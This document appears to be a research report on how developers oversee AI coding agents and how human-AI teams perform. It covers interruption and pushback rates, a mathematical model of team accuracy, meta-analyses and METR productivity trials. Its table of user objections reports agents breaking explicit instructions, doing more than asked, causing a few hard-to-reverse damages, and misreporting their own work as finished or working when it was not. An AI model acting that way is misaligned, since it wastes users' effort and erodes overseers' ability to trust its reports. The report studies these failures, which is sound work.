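The move to automatic approval could explain the whole increase only if people interrupted 21% of turns when they used it and 1% when they didn't, a difference of about 20 times. SWE-chat offers a rough comparison, since it groups sessions by how much of the committed code the agent wrote. Users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns in every group, including the one where the agent wrote nearly everything, so some of the increase in Anthropic's data probably has other causes.

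Experienced users may interrupt more of their turns because those turns contain more actions, and so more chances to interrupt. Anthropic's later study found about 5 actions per message for people who seemed to be novices at their task and 12 for experts. If the turns of new and experienced users differed by the same amount, new users' interruption rate of 5% would mean 1 interruption per 100 actions, and experienced users' rate of 9% would mean fewer, at 0.75. Experience with a tool isn't the same as expertise in a task, so this calculation only illustrates how much the comparison can depend on whether interruptions are counted per turn or per action.

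People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude classified, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32%. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14% the user had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Stopping an agent because it has done enough is a type of supervision, but it doesn't show that the user was looking for mistakes.

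Anthropic mentions two other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and new users may approve actions by hand only because that was the default. The people with 750 sessions were also unusual, because the comparison covers users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and reaching that number by publication took about five sessions a day. People who disliked working with an agent would have left long before they reached 750 sessions.

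In their survey, Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more freedom compensate by being more careful in other ways. More autonomy went with less careful approval in 48 of 77 combinations of task and action, and it was not significantly associated with the use of any safeguard. However, 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary.

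The logs therefore show fairly clearly that experienced users stop approving actions one by one, but it is much less certain that they monitor the agent more closely instead. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* concludes from the same figures that experienced users "don't intervene much more often", and even they leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. A person who watches an agent closely and has no objections produces the same log as one who isn't watching. Half of turns last less than about 45 seconds, so watching is often practical. It is less practical for the longest turns, as the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

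### What expertise adds

Anthropic's expertise study covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work. This may help explain why they reject so many plans and so few commands, since they may have clear opinions about what they want but little interest in which commands the agent uses.

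The model also rated how much users seemed to know about their task, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Task knowledge is different from programming skill, so an accountant who has never used Python can be an expert if she knows exactly which rules her script must enforce and notices when it breaks one. Expert sessions contained more than twice as many actions per message as novice ones, and about five times as much output.

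Most of that difference seems to come from the kind of work people do. After allowing for factors such as the type and value of the task, the user's occupation and the model, Anthropic found 9% more actions with each step up the scale. Over four steps, that compounds to an increase of about 41% (1.09⁴ = 1.41), compared with 140% in the unadjusted figures, which rise from 5 to 12.

Experts also recovered from problems more often. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test or a frustrated user, novices gave up without any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. The share of these sessions that ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, rose from 4% for novices to 15% for experts.

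These results fit the idea that people who know a subject are better at spotting an agent's mistakes, but they don't test it directly. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, and it judged success from the same transcript. A user may therefore have seemed less expert because the session went badly. A better test would be to plant the same error in the agent's work for both novices and experts.

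### How often users push back

Users interrupt agents much less often than they object to finished work. The September 2026 edition of SWE-chat contains almost 18,000 sessions and 229,000 user messages from more than 700 public projects. In its Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns and pushed back in other ways in 45.7%. The categories don't overlap, so users objected to or redirected the agent in about half of turns.

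Pushback doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake, because the labelling instructions also count a change of mind, such as "actually, let's do X instead". A language model applied the labels, and in a test on 100 messages it agreed with human experts 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback. If the other 21% were all messages wrongly labelled as pushback, the true rate of pushback would be about 25%. If they were all pushback that the model missed, it would be about 67%. Baumann and colleagues warn against taking the labels at face value.

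Users pushed back about as often when the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, which the researchers call "vibe coding", as when it wrote less. These users were clearly not passive, but they may not have been checking the code, since a user can report that a button doesn't work without reading the program.

### Why 59%, 65% and 44% are all correct

In the September edition, 59.4% of the code that agents wrote reached a commit, a measure the paper calls "coding efficiency". The paper also gives a "code survival rate" of 65.4%, which is higher because it excludes lines that the agent replaced itself, about 9% of the total. This makes the survival rate better for judging how people responded to the code the agent left them, while coding efficiency is better for judging how much of the agent's work was useful.

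The April edition reported 44.3%, also as a share of all agent-written code, so a different definition can't explain the gap of 15 percentage points. But the collection grew from 205 projects to 707, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%. Newer agents may also have written better code, or users may have become less selective.

The growth of vibe coding over the same months can't fully explain the increase. People keep 65.0% of the agent's code when vibe coding, compared with 55.9% when they write some of the code themselves. Even if every session had switched from shared coding to vibe coding, the share of code kept would have risen by only 9 points.

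Baumann and colleagues caution that people may keep a higher share of an agent's code because the code is better or because they examine it less. Their security results are a reason to take the second possibility seriously. People kept the largest share of agents' code when vibe coding, and an automatic scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 when people and agents both wrote code and 0.12 when people wrote all of it. However, the projects may differ in other ways, and a single scanner rule about how projects refer to outside tools accounted for a third of all the findings.

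Users seldom seem to reuse deleted agent code in another form, so the figures probably don't understate its usefulness by much. When the researchers examined 100 deleted passages by hand, 92 had not reappeared in any form. The figures leave out sessions whose output the user abandoned completely, and nobody knows how many there are. Only about 48% of the recorded sessions could be matched to commits clearly enough to be included.

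### What users object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied users' objections to coding agents. They combined 5,785 sessions from the earlier SWE-chat collection with 14,789 from another public source, for a total of 20,574. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the user corrected or resisted the agent, and a second pass discarded those that the evidence didn't support, leaving 16,118. Human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged 93% to be genuine. The table shows what the agent had done in these episodes. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an episode can have more than one label.

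| What the agent did | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misunderstood the request | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the user asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
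| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

Users objected to agents not following instructions about twice as often as to faulty code. One user, for example, asked for a minimal database change to allow empty values in one column, and the agent turned it into a much larger migration. When agents misreported their work, they usually claimed that something was finished or working when it wasn't. Developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave similar reasons for stepping in. Sixty-five percent did so because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

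In 90.5% of episodes, the agent's behaviour cost the user effort or trust but did no damage to the system. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. Tang and colleagues also report that 91% of visible resolutions came after the user objected, but only 9% of episodes had a visible resolution. In most of the rest, the conversation doesn't show what happened. The agent may have fixed the problem, and the user may have moved on without mentioning it.

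Tang and colleagues count about 5 episodes of objection per 100 user turns in command-line sessions, far fewer than the roughly 46 messages per 100 that Baumann and colleagues label as pushback in SWE-chat. The rates differ this much even though more than two-thirds of those command-line sessions came from SWE-chat. Tang and colleagues combine several messages about the same problem into one episode, and their second pass removed nearly half of the episodes found in the first. Neither figure is a direct count of agents' mistakes.

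Both methods miss people who reject an agent's work silently. Tang and colleagues include a problem only if the user wrote about it. A developer who deletes a bad function, corrects it by hand, closes the window or never notices the mistake leaves no objection in the conversation.

Silent rejection also distorts the proportions in the table, because some problems are easier to fix without comment. Suppose agents break 100 instructions and write 100 faulty functions. If users complain about 80 of the broken instructions but only 40 of the functions, and fix the other 60 functions themselves, broken instructions will look twice as common as faulty functions. Tang and colleagues expect this kind of gap, especially for small errors that people can fix in a code editor, so the true share of faulty code in editors may be higher than the table shows.

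The rate of objections per turn fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents may have made fewer mistakes, or users may have corrected more mistakes by hand or checked the work less closely. The conversations contain only what people chose to mention, so they aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

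## How these habits limit the performance of human-AI teams

A person who reviews an AI's answers can correct its mistakes, but she can also replace right answers with wrong ones. The team does better than the AI alone only if she corrects more answers than she makes wrong. Both numbers depend on which answers she rejects and how good her replacements are.

### Repaired errors and spoiled answers

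Let *p* be the probability that the AI is right. As before, the person accepts right answers with probability *a1* and wrong ones with probability *a0*. When she rejects an answer, she gives her own, which is right with probability *q1* if the AI was right and *q0* if the AI was wrong.

The team can reach a right answer in three ways. She can accept a right answer, reject a right answer but then give a right one herself, or reject a wrong answer and replace it with a right one. Adding up the probabilities gives

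team accuracy = *p*[*a1* + (1 − *a1*)*q1*] + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a0*)*q0*

Subtracting *p*, the accuracy of the AI alone, gives what the person adds:

gain = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a0*)*q0* − *p*(1 − *a1*)(1 − *q1*)

A team of a person and an AI is more accurate than the AI alone only if the person corrects the AI's wrong answers in more cases than she changes its right answers to wrong ones.

Suppose an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, so *p* is 0.90. The person using it accepts 70% of its wrong answers (*a0* = 0.70). When she rejects a right answer from the AI, her own answer is right 80% of the time (*q1* = 0.80), compared with 50% when she rejects a wrong one (*q0* = 0.50). The table compares two values of *a1*.

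| In 1,000 cases | *a1* = 0.95 | *a1* = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she rejects | 45 | 90 |
| Right answers she spoils | 9 | 18 |
| Wrong answers she rejects | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong answers she repairs | 15 | 15 |
| Team accuracy | 0.906 | 0.897 |

The team gets six more cases right than the AI alone if *a1* is 0.95, but three fewer if it is 0.90, even though she catches just as many of the AI's errors. If her own answers would be equally good in the cases she accepts, she would be right about 77% of the time without the AI. Both teams would be far better than she is alone, but only the team with an *a1* of 0.95 would be better than the AI.

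The formula also shows how suspicious she should be before overruling the AI. Rejecting an answer pays off, on average, only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds

(1 − *q1*) / (1 − *q1* + *q0*),

which is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%. With an *a1* of 0.95 she rejects 75 answers, of which 40% are wrong, so her rejections help. With an *a1* of 0.90 she rejects 120, of which only 25% are wrong, and they do harm. On a yes-or-no question the threshold is 50%, because rejecting one answer means giving the other. Every right answer she rejects is then spoiled and every wrong one repaired.

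### Why a better AI leaves less to add

The next table keeps the more successful person's habits the same and changes only the accuracy of the AI.

| AI alone | Repaired in 1,000 cases | Spoiled in 1,000 cases | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 45 | 7 | 0.738 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 8 | 0.822 |
| 0.90 | 15 | 9 | 0.906 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 9.5 | 0.948 |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 9.9 | 0.982 |

When an AI is more accurate, the person using it has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake. This person corrects 15% of the AI's errors and changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. She therefore improves on the AI's accuracy only if it gives fewer than 15 right answers for each wrong one, which is an accuracy below about 94%. If the AI were right 99% of the time and she still corrected 15% of its errors, she would have to change fewer than about 1 in 660 of its right answers to improve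 on it.

Real people's habits would change. They would probably learn to accept more of a better AI's answers, and so spoil fewer of them. But the AI's remaining errors may also be harder to notice. They seemed to be in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, where adding a person to the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught by less than one percentage point.

The team can sometimes do better if the person reviews less. Suppose the AI in the first example has high confidence in 800 of its 1,000 answers, 98% of which are right, and low confidence in the other 200, 58% of which are right. If the person with an *a1* of 0.90 reviews everything, she lowers the team's score from 900 to 897. If she reviews only the 200 low-confidence answers, she does a fifth of the work. Assuming her habits don't change, she corrects about 13 wrong answers and makes about 2 right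 ones wrong, so the team gets about 910 right.

### The average result in experiments

Human-AI teams usually do better than people alone but worse than whichever does better alone, the person or the AI. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare scores on different scales, the paper used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

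People with an AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. The next table compares the human-AI teams with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. A negative number means the team did worse.

| Results included | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
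| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |

In decision tasks, participants chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, they produced open-ended work, such as a text or an image. The average for creation tasks comes from only 34 results and could be zero, so it doesn't show that teams do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. But the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant.

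Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks divide more naturally between a person and an AI. A person can have the idea for a picture or a report and leave the routine details to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the AI and the person each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. The formula describes this arrangement, but it fits writing less well because writers can keep one sentence of a draft and change the next.

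People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, which may help explain why it mattered so much whether the person or the AI was better alone. Someone who is better at the task than the AI can ignore its bad advice and use the rest, but someone who is worse has to decide when to overrule it. The formula shows how few mistakes that person can make before overruling the AI does more harm than good.

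These comparisons are demanding because they measure the team against the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Random error tends to inflate the higher of two measured scores, so the better of the two probably looks slightly better than it is. The analysis also leaves out tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone. Where the law or safety requires a person to decide, comparing the team with people alone may be more useful.

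Almost none of the experiments used modern generative AI, so Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for newer systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, they describe using AI agents to find the papers, decide which to include and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the new meta-analysis covered 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but they did worse by 0.35 than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI.

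The second figure is based on far less evidence than the first, because only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces the deficit to 0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an agent from a different model family agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. Even so, two almost entirely separate sets of studies show the same overall pattern.

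The 2024 analysis and the newer studies differ more on when teams do well. In the 2024 analysis, teams outperformed both the person and the AI when the person was the stronger of the two. In the newer studies, teams did much better than people alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was. A team that outperforms its stronger member also outperforms the weaker one, so the earlier gain should have appeared again. The average gain for teams with a stronger person may therefore depend on the tasks that researchers happened to choose.

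In the newer studies, teams that divided the work, for example by subtask, did better on both comparisons. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned subtasks in advance, too few to show a clear effect. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer studies they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that neither result establishes a cause. Researchers who divide the work may also choose tasks that are easy to divide, and the analysis tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests.

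### Bird photographs and hotel reviews

One research group used the same design for several tasks, and two of the tasks had opposite results. Participants saw each item with the AI's prediction and, in some cases, a description of how accurate the AI was on items of that type. Vaccaro and colleagues report the share of correct answers.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
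| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The bird task is a clear case of complementary performance. The AI was wrong about 27 of every 100 birds, and the team got 17 more right than the AI did. People must therefore have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors (63%), and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. In the hotel review task, people introduced more errors than they corrected.

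Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Some arithmetic supports this. If people's errors were unrelated to the AI's, only the person would be right about 22 birds in 100, and only the AI about 14. Someone who kept her own answer in those 36 cases would be right more often than not. With the reviews, only the person would be right about 15 in 100, and only the AI about 33. People could still improve on the AI's answers, but they had to recognise the 15 cases among those 48, with judgement little better than chance.

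This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two tasks differ in more than people's ability. People may easily see from a photograph that the AI has named the wrong bird, while a fake review contains nothing obviously false. The descriptions of the AI's accuracy may also have helped people more in one task than the other.

### A model with fewer accepted suggestions that saved more time

A team can also benefit by working faster, even if its answers are no better. Companies can count accepted suggestions much more easily than they can measure time saved, but more accepted suggestions don't always mean more time saved. In *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024), 243 people, mostly computer science students, had 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, and the others had either code completion or a chat window, powered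 by one of several models.

People without AI spent an average of 400 seconds on each task. The table shows how this time changed with the three models the researchers tested in both forms. CodeLlama-34b and CodeLlama-7b are versions of the same model with 34 billion and 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Model | Completions accepted | Change in time per task |
|---|---|---|
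| GPT-3.5 | 15% | −78 seconds |
| CodeLlama-34b | 5% | −64 seconds |
| CodeLlama-7b | 9% | +10 seconds |

People accepted fewer suggestions from the larger CodeLlama model than from the smaller one and rated its completions less helpful (3.3 out of 10, compared with 4.2), yet only the larger model seemed to save them time. A company that chose between the two by acceptance rate or user ratings would have picked the smaller model.

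An acceptance rate counts every acceptance equally, whether the suggestion saves a minute or causes a bug. Accepted code from the larger model was more likely to remain unchanged after 15, 30 and 60 seconds, so it probably needed less correction. More than half of the people who commented on the larger model's completions said the model lacked context, and some suggestions were in the wrong programming language. Such suggestions are annoying, but a programmer can reject them at a glance, so they may take up little time.

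The difference in acceptance could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.19), and so could the 64-second difference in time (*p* = 0.12). The times also cover people who used either completion or chat, while the acceptance rates cover completion only. Among chat users, those with the larger model were about 23% faster than those with the smaller one, so chat may account for much of the difference in time. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished. The experiment is better evidence that acceptance is a poor guide to time saved than evidence about these particular models.

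The effect of AI also depended on the task. AI reduced the time people spent manipulating data by 26% and editing existing code by 17%, but increased the time they spent on algorithm puzzles by 11%. Models that scored higher on a standard coding test didn't save people proportionately more time. The chat version of GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than that of CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only about 8% faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

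### Experienced developers on their own projects

METR, the organisation that recorded developers working on their own projects, ran a randomised trial in the same setting in early 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

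The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

The 19% figure accounts for differences in task difficulty. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the tasks done with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by how long the developers had expected them to take without it. The developers listed the tasks before knowing whether they could use AI, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into several.

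To see how developers spent their time, Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in segments of about ten seconds. They then excluded recordings with technical faults, forbidden use of AI, or a length that didn't match the time the developer had reported, which left 84 hours from 74 tasks.

When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more. In the Copilot labelling study, where sessions were much shorter, participants spent 22.4% of their time checking suggestions.

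Reviewing and waiting don't fully explain the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and waiting take up 13% of the longer time, or about 15 minutes. That leaves about 104 minutes for everything else, which is no less than the whole task takes without AI. Any time developers saved on writing and searching seems to have gone to prompts, testing, idle time and other work. This calculation is rough because it applies shares from the labelled recordings to the average for all tasks.

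Developers accepted less than 44% of what Cursor generated. That is a higher rate than in most studies of code completion, so someone who looked only at acceptances might have concluded that the tool was working well. But each accepted piece of code also has to make up for the time spent on failed attempts. If a developer spends five minutes prompting, waiting and reviewing each time, then at a 44% acceptance rate an accepted piece has to save her more than 11 minutes of writing (5/0.44), after subtracting the time she spends correcting it, for AI to save time overall. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before reverting all the changes and doing it by hand.

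Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes. Their projects have strict standards, and the developers knew things about them that nobody had written down, such as why an odd line was needed for an older version. An AI without that knowledge can write working code that an experienced maintainer still has to change.

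Developers could have stopped using the tool at any time, but they probably kept using it because they didn't notice that it slowed them down. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and 69% continued to use Cursor after the study. A person can reasonably prefer an easier two hours to a harder hour and 40 minutes, but most of these developers seem to have believed that AI made their work both easier and faster.

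The result applies to a narrow group. Developers slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and not at all on those where they had predicted the largest benefit. In two earlier trials with set tasks, people were 56% and 21% faster with AI. One of those tasks was to write a basic web server, which needs no knowledge of an existing project and closely resembles code that appears many times in models' training data. Sixteen developers are also too few to show much about how experience with the tools affects speed. The one developer recorded as having used Cursor for more than 50 hours was faster with AI. But another later told the researchers that he had used it for over 100 hours, and including him reduced the estimated benefit for developers with more than 50 hours from about 25% to zero.

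### A second trial and the tasks developers withheld

Newer tools may well have changed the result, but they have also made it harder to measure. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) reports on a second trial, which METR started in August 2025. The trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who completed over 800 tasks. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

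The original developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both estimates suggest a speed-up, but the intervals also include a slowdown. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable because some tasks and developers are missing from it. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others declined to take part, and one finished none of the tasks for which he couldn't use AI.

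Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on 60 of them and half the time on the other 40, so over all 100 tasks it saves 23 hours, or 23%. If she submits only the 60 because she doesn't want to do the other 40 without AI, the trial will find a saving of 5%. METR therefore thinks that its estimates are probably too low, and that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It says the new data is only very weak evidence of the size of that increase.

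Other changes complicate the comparison with the first trial. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who used agents often did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. Some also said the quality of their finished work differed with and without AI, for example in how much documentation or how many tests they chose to write.

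METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same assigned tasks. Another option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then find it harder to avoid AI-free work by choosing tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join.

Time saved can also overstate value gained. Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to build a chart that would have taken a researcher a day. If she would never have made the chart without AI, she hasn't saved a day. For this reason, METR (2026) designed its February to April survey of 349 technical workers to measure how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. But the answers are the workers' own estimates, and in the first trial such estimates were wrong about whether AI had saved any time.

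### What a log can establish without a comparison group

An event log records what people did with an AI, but not what they would have done without one. Suppose a programmer finishes a task in an hour, accepts half of the suggestions and keeps nearly all of the accepted code. The log would be the same whether the task would have taken her 90 minutes alone, so that she saved half an hour, or 50 minutes, so that she lost ten.

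The same applies to accuracy. In the first example, the person with an *a1* of 0.95 accepts 92.5% of the AI's answers, and the team scores 0.906. With someone who accepted a random 92.5% without reading them, the team would score 0.890. With someone who accepted everything, it would score 0.900. The first two people have the same acceptance rate, so you can't distinguish them from a log without knowing the right answers.

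A log can still put limits on how much typing a tool saves and how much reading time it takes up. If people delete every accepted suggestion within a minute, the tool isn't saving them any typing, although it may be giving them ideas. If suggestions are on the screen for only three minutes in an hour, people can't have spent more than three minutes reading them before deciding whether to accept them. Neither fact shows whether the tool helped overall.

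Output is easy to count from logs, but it can mislead as a measure of productivity. In METR's first trial, developers wrote 47% more code with AI, relative to how long they had expected the task to take. The increase could be chance (*p* = 0.16), but a company that measured productivity in lines of code would have recorded a large gain, even though the trial found a loss. The comparison of typed characters in *Evolving with AI* also measures output, and its AI users had chosen to use AI, so they may have differed from the non-users in other ways.

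Extra code can also create work for other people. Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers with AI produced 30% more code and 23% more pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project). They found no statistically significant increase in finished software, according to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*. The average time to review and merge a pull request rose from 7.03 days to 10.48, and reviewers wrote 35% more comments on each. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* describes a study in which developers with AI likewise wrote much more code without releasing correspondingly more software. When a developer accepts code quickly and leaves the checking to a colleague, her editor's log records the time she saved but omits the colleague's extra work.

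Studies can also disagree because they measure different things, such as lines of code or hours. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used about five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple answer for every setting.

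A company could create a comparison group by switching suggestions off for randomly chosen developers and using its logs to measure how long their work takes to pass review. The company would include all of their work, so developers couldn't keep a task out of the results. They could still postpone the tasks they least wanted to do by hand until suggestions came back, so the company would have to keep suggestions off for longer than those tasks could be postponed.
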